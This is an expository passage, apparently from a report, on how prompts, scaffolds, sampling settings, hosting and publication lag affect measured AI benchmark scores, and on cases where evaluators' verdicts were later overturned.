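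Holding tasks back makes the final score less precise. NAAIMES suggests keeping 20–30% of tasks for the final test. For GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of 198 graduate-level science questions, that would be 40 to 59 questions, and a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 to 15 points. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

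### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known demonstration of prompting's effect is *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, then sent that reasoning back and asked for the final answer. This raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. When the prompt included eight worked examples and the model still wrote out its reasoning, it scored 93.0% and 48.7%.

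Combining techniques could raise scores further. Google's largest PaLM model scored 12.5% on GSM8K with a plain prompt and 43.0% with the added sentence. When the researchers also had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, it scored 70.1%. Someone who tested it with only the plain prompt would have seen less than a fifth of that accuracy.

The sentence didn't help on every test. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Results on StrategyQA, another commonsense test, depended on how the researchers asked for the final answer. With one wording, step-by-step reasoning seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, but with another, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 52.3%. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so 12.7% is far worse than guessing, most likely because many replies contained no usable answer. The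 gain on GSM8K was about the same with either wording.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 30 points on one benchmark is hard to compare with a gain of ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG). Take a model trained with an amount of computing C, add a technique such as a new prompt or tool, and measure its score. Then estimate C′, the amount of computing it would take to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique. The gain is the ratio of the two:

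CEG = C′ / C

Both models should come from the same family, with each trained as efficiently as possible.

On GSM8K, step-by-step prompting improved Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (weights) by more than moving to the 540-billion version did. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so the computing used was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the prompting had about the same effect as using 9 times as much training computing (540/62). The true figure could be higher, because the smaller model with step-by-step prompting did better than the larger one without it. It could also be lower, because larger models generally need more data for efficient training, and this one got no more than the smaller one. A better-trained model might have matched its score with less computing.

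| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of an answer, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, less on others | 5–50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| Toolformer, a small model trained to use five tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 1 |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 |
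| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |

Any fine-tuning these techniques required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A high CEG on one benchmark doesn't make a small model equal to a large one in general, though. With a calculator, Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3 at mathematics, but a translation tool didn't significantly improve its translation.

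Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other researchers' papers and ran no experiments of their own. They could often calculate only a lower bound, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Their measure does not work when a tool lets a model do something new, such as run a chemistry experiment, because no amount of extra training would let the model do it without the tool. Step-by-step prompting produced smaller gains in the more recent models they looked at.

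### Developers now do much of the work

Gains are smaller partly because companies do more of the elicitation before they release a model. METR (2024) measured this by testing several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that it had kept out of its own development work. In the same simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks after its main training, while the version OpenAI released in June 2023, which was further trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 30%.

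METR then tried to improve on that by adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and by having the model propose eight actions at every step. Another model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Success rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two widely used public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

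METR had spent only a day or two on the raw model, so its results may exaggerate how much OpenAI's training added. It also lacked full access to GPT-4, so a better-equipped team might have gained more than eight points. Still, the results suggest that once a developer has trained a model well, an outsider can more easily lower its score with a bad set-up than raise it much with a clever one.

### Does prompt wording still matter?

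Reasoning models write out intermediate work without being asked, so telling them to do so should add little. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times per prompt. The instruction "Think step by step" raised the average scores of OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3% and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3%, while answers took 20–80% longer.

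Older models without a reasoning mode gained more from the phrase, up to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. That comparison overstates the benefit, because the alternative prompt told models to answer without thinking, and many already reasoned briefly when given neither instruction. The phrase could also make a model less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2%.

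Other popular phrases have done no better. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, telling six models to act as experts did not consistently improve accuracy on graduate-level questions and sometimes made the answers worse. In *chain-of-thought in large language models*, the blogger bythyag found that GPT-4 variants and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93–96% on two tests with or without step-by-step prompting. One of the tests was GSM8K, where such prompting had once quadrupled scores. Models that score this high have little room to improve, so the result mainly shows that step-by-step prompting is no longer necessary on GSM8K.

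Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the prompt and sampling settings. The benchmark has 198 questions, so a six-point spread could easily be due to chance.

These experiments used short exam questions and models that companies have since replaced, and they tested phrases that add no information. Prompts that restrict the answer or bury the important instruction can still make results worse, as they did in the asthma and car-wash tests.

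### How much do scaffolds add?

On tasks that take many steps, the scaffold (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) often matters more than the wording of the question. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. The second has the model write a full plan before using any tools. The third uses the same model as planner, actor and rater.

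For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points on the harder questions, excluding runs that a software bug interrupted. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points, and it stayed close to that on the questions that every set-up completed at least once. The bug mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds, so counting interrupted runs as failures understates their advantage. Counted that way, the gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

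On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The experiment can't show how much of this difference would remain in ordinary use, because Starace kept reasoning modes off to control costs. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the difference.

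Comparisons between competent scaffolds tend to find smaller differences. In 2026, METR compared the coding products Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds, because sceptics of its results thought that such heavily engineered products should do much better. METR's earlier tests had suggested that they probably wouldn't. The comparison used METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled the tasks to check the result, Claude Code beat the simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat the METR scaffold it was compared with in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

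One explanation is that companies build these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. The products may be better for a programmer at a keyboard, but METR's test didn't measure that.

Scaffolds that solve similar numbers of tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. On a tight token budget, the scaffold that used more tokens would run out first, and the model would look less capable.

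Updates to a scaffold don't reliably improve it either. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study that kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding scaffold, on 50 software problems. Success rates ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend. Chance could explain much of that range on so few problems, but a tester who picked a bad release would have had no obvious way to know.

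### Sampling settings

Someone who uses a model through an API or runs it on their own hardware also has to choose settings that a chat app normally hides. *Temperature* controls how random the choice of each token is. *Top-p* limits the choice to the most likely tokens, up to a given total probability. A *random seed* fixes the sequence of random draws.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues varied these settings on nine small open-weight models solving competition math problems.

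| What changed | Largest difference found |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points |
| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p | 8 points |
| Computer hardware | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

These numbers would probably be smaller for larger models and longer tests. Two of the three benchmarks had only 30 and 40 questions, so one answer moved the score by about three points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

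Testers often set the temperature to zero to make results easier to repeat. In these experiments, higher temperatures made scores less stable but generally higher, so setting it to zero could have lowered the score. Short output limits also reduced accuracy, as did leaving out the *chat template* (the hidden markers that show a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends) for models trained on conversations.

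Poor testing also produced false gains. OpenRS is a training method whose developers reported improvements of 10–15%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the original model when they repeated the tests with equal care for both models.

### The same model from different companies

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and the copies don't always work equally well. Epoch AI tested several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies and found that each model's results varied by company. Some companies returned empty or unfinished answers, some cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised, and others rejected requests because too many had arrived at once.

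A less obvious fault affected gpt-oss, which has three levels of reasoning. Epoch AI accessed Amazon's copy through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. The chosen reasoning level never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three. A tester who didn't know this might have concluded that extra reasoning does not improve gpt-oss's performance.

Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong answers, so its comparison reflects both the quality of the answers and the reliability of the service. It normally clears such errors before publishing a score. Hosts may also store a model's weights with less numerical precision to save money, and NAAIMES lists this among the ways a copy can become worse than the original.

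Hosting problems affect new models most. Hosting companies served GLM-4.6 noticeably less well than the more established Qwen3, and Epoch AI says new releases often have bugs that companies fix over time. People who test a model in its first week, when public interest is highest, may be testing it when hosting is at its worst.

The type of API can matter too. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own API and the standard format that most hosts support. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. Epoch AI's notes on methods list the older Chat Completions format for OpenAI models, so even a specialist's scores may be slightly low.

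NAAIMES recommends running a few questions first to see whether the results roughly match the developer's published score. This should work well on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI found no significant differences between its own results for leading models and the developers' figures. Epoch AI says its ECI uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across reasoning settings and hosts. This keeps a faulty host from lowering a model's score, but it also gives lucky runs more influence.

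An outside evaluator can get a different score from the developer's without making a mistake. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that in 2025 Epoch AI measured OpenAI's o3 at around 10% on FrontierMath, well below the company's highest figure. Epoch AI's score matched the lower of the figures OpenAI had published the previous December. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems to get the higher figure.

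## How far behind the frontier are published studies?

Academic studies often test a model that its developer has already replaced, whereas both sides in the dispute over o3's score were testing a current one. Peer review can delay publication by months more. If the abstract describes what "AI" can do, readers can't easily tell that the finding is about an old or cheap version.

The largest attempt to measure this is *Frontier Lag*, an audit that David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor revised in September 2026. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers dated from January 2022 to 1 April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Gemini". Of 112,303 candidate records, they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. They used an inexpensive language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the titles and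 abstracts, and the full text of the 4,766 papers with a readable copy. They coded a sample by hand to check its output.

They divide the distance between a study and the best available AI into three parts:

- *Temporal lag*: a better model had come out by the time of the test.
- *Tier lag*: the same family already included a stronger model released within 90 days of the one tested, as when researchers used GPT-4o mini although GPT-4o was available.
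- *Configuration underspecification*: the paper doesn't say whether the model had tools, a scaffold or a reasoning mode.

Temporal lag and tier lag both come from testing a weaker model. When a study omits configuration details, readers can't judge how large the elicitation gap might be.

### Measuring the distance

For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor take the highest-scoring model it tested, m, and the date of the test, d. They then calculate:

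ECI gap = (highest ECI of any publicly available model on date d) − ECI(m)

Only 18.4% of the full texts give a test date. For all other papers, the audit assumes that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the model came out if that was later.

Suppose a paper published on 1 March 2026 tested GPT-4o but doesn't give the test date. The audit would date the test to early September 2025, when the best public model was GPT-5. Epoch AI currently scores GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-4o at 129, so the gap would be about 21 points. If the researchers had run the test in August 2024, the best public model would have been Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a score of 130, and the gap would have been about one point.

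The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers with a scored model. The gap was zero in 17% of them because the researchers had used the best public model of the day. A model's ECI score doesn't depend on a study's settings, so the gap measures the loss from using a weaker model but not any loss from a weak set-up.

The best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of 10.45 points represents roughly nine months of progress. For models without reasoning, the pace was only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap would represent about 21 months. Converting points to months is also unreliable when researchers choose a cheaper model. In about a tenth of the papers, the gap was exactly 12.63 points, which is mostly the difference between the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-4 was already available on the assumed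 test dates, so those researchers did not need to wait for a better model.

The gap widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Over roughly the same period, the best public score rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the models researchers used improved only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers in the first quarter of 2026.

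The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 in 2024, then rose to 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The dip probably reflects a slow period at the frontier. Epoch AI scores the original GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, at 129. A researcher who spent a year on a GPT-4 study in that period fell only slightly behind, but the same delay left studies much further behind after reasoning models arrived.

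### How firm is the 10-point figure?

The result depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't report. Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the calculation with other assumed delays for the papers that gave no test date.

| Assumed delay from test to publication | Median gap | Widening per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
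| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

In the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap is only 3.52 points. That is close to the gap estimated for a one-year delay, so researchers may take longer to publish than the audit assumes. But these papers may not be typical either, because the papers with readable full texts came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was small in 2024.

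A longer delay would mean that researchers chose better models than the audit suggests but that their results became outdated before publication, so the literature would be no more current for readers. The row with no delay comes closest to a reader's position on publication day. Its 14.84 points equal about 13 months of progress at the recent pace.

Unversioned model names are another weak point. When a paper said only "ChatGPT", the audit assumed GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, even if the paper appeared in 2026. This affected 1,897 papers, or 15% of the papers with a gap. In 189 of these, the full text named an identifiable OpenAI model. The assumption had exaggerated the gap in 119 of those 189 papers and understated it in none.

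Alternative readings of "ChatGPT" give lower medians. If tests from 13 May 2024 onwards used GPT-4o, the median gap is 9.01 points, but this reading is sometimes too generous, because researchers had used an older model in 46 of the 75 papers that allowed a check. Excluding every paper that mentions ChatGPT without a version gives 7.49 points. Assuming everyone used the best OpenAI model in ChatGPT at the time, including on paid plans, gives 2.21 points. The gap still widened by at least 3.4 points a year under all three readings.

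The assumption matters most for the papers that look most out of date. In 2025, 810 papers had GPT-3.5 or something older as their main model, but only 174 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others referred only to "ChatGPT".

Choosing each paper's strongest model makes the gap look smaller. When Gringras and Salahshoor used the model furthest behind, the median rose to 14.01. People also find it hard to identify a paper's main model. The two hand-coders chose the same one in only 72% of papers, and under the study's own protocol, agreement that low should have halted the work until the method was revised. Gringras and Salahshoor discovered this afterwards and report it.

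The tier figure depends on how the audit paired models. In the 4,014 papers with a stronger sibling available, the median difference was again 12.63 points. The audit counted only siblings with higher scores, so the difference could not have been negative. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 make up 2,588 of the pairs, and the audit used dates for them that are exactly 90 days apart, just inside its window. With OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, the pair falls one day outside the window and the median drops to 8.54 points.

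Published studies tend to test models below the frontier, and the gap has grown since 2024. Its size is much less certain. The typical gap at the time of testing could be a few points or more than ten, depending on reasonable choices about dates and names.

### What abstracts claim and leave out

Testing an old model does little harm if readers know which model was tested. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make a *class-level claim*, meaning a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" in general. The odds of such a claim rose by 23% with each year of publication.

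DeepSeek found class-level claims in about 42% of abstracts, and the researchers corrected that figure after comparing its labels with their own. In the 231 papers coded by hand, the share was 53.2%. The corrected estimate would have been 50.2% if one coder's judgement had settled every disagreement and 58.6% if the other's had, so "about half" is a safe summary. All class-level claims also count equally, although a conclusion about language models is easier to defend when it is drawn from 20 leading systems than when it is drawn from GPT-4o mini.

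Readers rarely learn how the model was set up. Among papers that tested models capable of reasoning, 2.2% of abstracts (23 of 1,044) and 21.2% of full texts (111 of 524) reported whether reasoning was on. The full-text figure is the fairer measure because abstracts have little room for settings. Only 5.6% of the relevant full texts mentioned whether the model had tools, while 71.9% described the prompting strategy. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts (about 1%) gave every applicable configuration detail.

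The audit also found that 8.9% of papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning had all three problems. These papers tested a model at least 12 points behind, had a weak or unreported set-up, and drew a class-level conclusion without comparing the model with people. The share rises to 36.8% if either the class-level conclusion or the missing human comparison is enough, while a stricter rule for the set-up leaves one paper out of 9,434. These percentages depend too much on the definition to be a good guide to how often readers are misled.

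The data do not support the suspicion that sceptics choose weak models in order to report failures. Papers with negative conclusions tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. Within journals alone, the negative papers were 0.90 points further behind, which is about three weeks of progress. Positive and negative papers therefore tested models about equally far behind the frontier, and a study that finds AI "promising" may also understate current systems.

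The audit also does not show that any particular finding is wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge. They did not rerun any of the studies, and they do not know whether researchers chose older models because of cost, access or habit.

### The fall from 80.8% to 9.9%

Gringras and Salahshoor constructed an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to show how several shortcomings might combine. Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting solved an average of 80.8% of the problems over 25 trials. They then applied nine downgrades, each reducing the remaining score by some proportion, which left a final score of 9.9%, about an eighth of the original.

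The calculation multiplies the steps together, which assumes that each downgrade removes the same share of the score regardless of the others. Nine steps that each keep 90% of the score would leave 39% of it, so modest losses can compound into a large one. However, the actual steps do not isolate the losses they are named after.

| Downgrade | Share of score kept | Score afterwards | What else changed |
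|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 90% | 72.7% | Claude Opus 4.6 became Opus 4 |
| Tier | 88% | 64.0% | Opus 4 became the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 53% | 33.9% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet became Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 69% | 23.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet became OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Five others combined | About 42% | 9.9% | Estimates based on other published tests |

Only the first three steps come from measured scores on this benchmark, and the model also changes at each of them. The other six are estimates. The step labelled "tools" is especially misleading because its fraction comes from two companies' models running in the same scaffold, so it reflects the difference between the models more than the effect of removing tools.

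The scaffold step removes nearly half the score, far more than Epoch AI found on this benchmark when it switched scaffolds with the same model. Epoch AI tested only working scaffolds, so a very poor one could lower the score more, but much of the loss in the example probably comes from the older model. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge these problems and present the example as an illustration, and the 9.9% was not measured by running a model in the final configuration.

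### Two other audits

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, and measured the time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The paper covers only medicine and measures the age of the models, not their capability.

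Some increase was inevitable because a model family with no new releases gets three months older every quarter. If medical researchers had kept using their 2023 mix of families, the average would have reached almost 33 months. Their switch to newer families offset only 56% of the ageing.

The most rigorous studies used the oldest models. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted without peer review). Half of the trials that named a model family did not specify the version.

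Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag more to the choice of model than to slow research. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family with no releases since the start of 2024. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other studies.

That comparison includes only 22 trials, and its method could hide delays. It dates each study by the latest release of the named model family available at publication, so a slow trial that used the GPT-4 of early 2023 is treated as if it had used a later version. A trial that began in 2023 with GPT-3.5, then the standard model in free ChatGPT, would count as having chosen a discontinued family. Slow timelines may therefore explain more of the lag than the paper concludes.

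*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 papers published in the year to July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication, and 35 of the papers tested at least one model family that already had a public successor. Only three had clearly repeated any tests on a successor. Iacono chose the papers for variety and coded them alone, with an AI model helping to find them, so the figures describe only those 40 papers.

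| | *Frontier Lag* | Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Iacono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 18,574, several fields | 11,628, medicine | 40, chosen for variety |
| Measure | ECI points behind the best public model when tested | Age of newest named model at publication | Age of newest named model at publication |
| Main result | Median of 10.45 points | Average of 18 months by mid-2026 | Median of 281 days |
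| Slower publications | Journals: 12.63 points | Randomised trials: 21 months | Journals: 395 days |
| Preprints | 2.91 points | 3 months | 56 days |

Iacono's 281 days happen to match the nine months calculated from the ECI gap, but the two figures measure different things. A model's distance from the frontier depends on its size and the pace of progress, as well as its age.

The three audits agree more clearly that preprints test more current models than journal articles do. *Frontier Lag* may exaggerate this difference because it assumes a 180-day delay between testing and publication even for preprints, which researchers can post soon after a test. But the other two audits show the same pattern without estimating the test date.

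### From a study to a headline

In February 2025, researchers put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all common subjects of misinformation. The journal *BMJ Open* published the study 14 months later, in April 2026. By then the best public model scored about 16 ECI points higher than the best one available during the tests.

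The researchers deliberately made the questions difficult. One of them, Tiller, described an adversarial approach that put the chatbots under "strain" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* explains that the questions were meant to push the chatbots towards misleading advice. The researchers rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 30% rated only "somewhat" problematic.

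The finding became broader as it spread. The press release from the publisher, BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, includes both levels of severity in its title and the test date in its text. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, also gave the date in its text, but its headline, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, is in the present tense and refers to chatbots in general. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay then wrote that chatbots were giving problematic advice "in about half of user interactions".

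That last version is wrong even for the chatbots of February 2025. The researchers did not sample users' conversations, and bad answers to half of a set of deliberately difficult questions are weak evidence of how often ordinary users get bad advice. Newer chatbots may also handle the same questions better, but someone would have to test them to find out.

### Why slow studies are still worth doing

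In February 2026, Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* cited an Oxford study of health advice as an example of research on outdated models. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". But Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, argues in the same article that peer-reviewed studies are necessary because the only other checks on AI development are inside the companies. A developer can test its newest model first, but outsiders have good reason to want a test that the developer did not design.

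How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on what it is about. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Reiter sees little value in knowing which of two obsolete models scored higher. The best score among a group of models is more useful because it shows how close a problem was to being solved. Reiter is most interested in failures that all the models share, since these may point to a basic limit of the technology.

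A failure shared by several models can still have a temporary cause. Models from the same period often lack the same feature. For example, most models released before late 2024 had no reasoning mode, and most of the GPT models that failed the car-wash question passed with reasoning turned on. A failure common to several old models is a good reason to test new ones, but it does not show that the new ones will fail.

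Reiter holds optimists to the same standard. Anyone who says a newer model has fixed a problem needs data to show it. Progress on general benchmarks makes improvement likely on many tasks, but an average gain does not show that a particular fault is gone.

Iacono makes a related distinction between the age of a model and the *currency* of a claim, meaning how well the evidence still supports it. A ranking of models can go out of date with the next release, but a finding about how far patients trust a chatbot, or how hospital staff fit it into their work, may last much longer. The claim "language models score 68%" may already be false when it appears in print, but it will remain true if it names the model and the date, as in "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, scored 68%."

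A detailed record becomes more valuable once a company withdraws the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) names 15 models, and by 17 August 2026 its authors could no longer query ten of them. Nobody can retest a withdrawn model with a better prompt or with reasoning turned on, so the original paper may be the only evidence of what the model could do.

Iacono suggests that researchers publish dated results quickly as preprints and leave journals to assess the claims that should last. This would shorten the publication delay, but researchers could still choose to test old models. Three of the preprints in Iacono's audit appeared on 15 July 2026, and the newest model tested in each was between 455 and 722 days old.

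## Which outside verdicts were overturned, and what overturned them?

When a newer model passes a test that its predecessor failed, the original finding is still true of the older model. But when someone gets the same model to pass with a better set-up, or shows that the scoring or the comparison with people was unfair, they reveal a mistake in the original conclusion. People arguing about AI often treat both kinds of reversal as evidence that sceptics test badly.

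### GPT-3 and the glass of juice

An early version of the argument concerned GPT-3, a model OpenAI introduced in 2020 that continued whatever text a user supplied. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wanted to test its common sense, but OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague with access ran their prompts. They published the results that August in *MIT Technology Review* as *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In the best-known example, a thirsty person with a cold has absent-mindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

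Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who did have access, argued that failures like this often came from the prompt, and wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence."

Marcus and Davis had anticipated the objection. They reported that GPT-3 got the juice question right when a longer prompt asked it to choose between "dangerous" and "safe", but complained that nobody could tell in advance which wording would work. They disagreed with Gwern less about what GPT-3 had done than about whether to judge it by what any prompt could bring out, as he did, or by whether a user could rely on the answer.

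In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the prompts from the published failures on a newer version of GPT-3, which answered most of them correctly. By then the examples were famous, so they may have been in the newer model's training data.

### Same model, better set-up

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing the limits of language models. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) picked out 23 on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. Models including GPT-3 and PaLM had fallen short when asked for a direct answer, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). When the prompts included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17. Codex was not among the models in the original BIG-Bench results,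 so part of its success may be due to a better model rather than the prompting.

Even after this result, *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) repeated the old verdict. It cites Suzgun and colleagues but describes the 23 tasks as "actually unsolvable by current language models".

In a more famous case, GPT-4 Turbo's score on part of Meta's CyberSecEval 2 rose from 5% to 100%. Meta had concluded that language models "have a ways to go" on these tests. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, objected that Meta's prompt allowed only a bare answer, with no reasoning. They reran the original prompt, then tested the same models in their own scaffold, Naptime, which let the models reason, use tools and check their work.

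| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Meta's paper | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, with an unintended easy solution removed | – | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, the Naptime scaffold accounted for most of the improvement. Twenty attempts with the original prompt scored only 0.20, all of it partial credit. On the memory tests, more attempts and a more sensitive crash detector raised the score to 0.42 without Naptime. With one attempt each and the same detector, Naptime scored 0.36 and the original prompt 0.32.

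Naptime barely helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests. The model scored 0.21 after 20 attempts, compared with 0.19 with the original prompt. Even that score may be an underestimate, because the small Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

They overturned the scores but agreed with much of Meta's practical conclusion. They thought models still had to improve substantially before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work.

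### Gemini 2.5 Pro at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks the world's best high-school students to write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven marks. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested publicly available models on the 2025 problems soon after the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 of 42 marks. The best model, GPT-5, scored 16, but a bronze medal required 19. The team called its online report *Not Even Bronze*.

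This was not a casual test. Each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. Expert graders graded the winning solution, and the team repeated the procedure four times. One run through the six problems cost about $108 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A grader who looked at some of the unselected solutions estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament.

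Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then solved five of the six problems with the same Gemini model. Their pipeline works like this:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves its own draft, which gives it a fresh allowance of reasoning tokens.
3. In a separate request, the model acts as an IMO grader. It lists every fault it finds as either a critical error, which breaks the proof, or a justification gap, where the argument needs more support.
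4. The model can review this list, because some of the complaints may be mistaken.
5. It corrects the solution, and the pipeline returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the grading repeatedly, and gives up on one whose serious faults persist.

Choosing the best of 32 drafts helps only if one of them is good, whereas the pipeline can repair a flawed draft.

| Problem | Average marks out of 7 in Balunovic and colleagues' test | Pipeline, first version | Pipeline, later version |
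|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Solved with a hint | Solved |
| 2 | 0.0 | Solved with a hint | Solved |
| 3 | 5.0 | Solved | Solved |
| 4 | 3.3 | Solved | Solved |
| 5 | 4.0 | Solved | Solved |
| 6 | 0.0 | Not solved | Not solved |

The first version gave the model short hints to use mathematical induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Choosing a method is part of solving a problem, so a fair count of that version excludes both problems. The other three problems are worth 21 marks, which would still have been enough for bronze. Huang and Yang later removed the hints without changing their code, and the model solved both problems with more computation.

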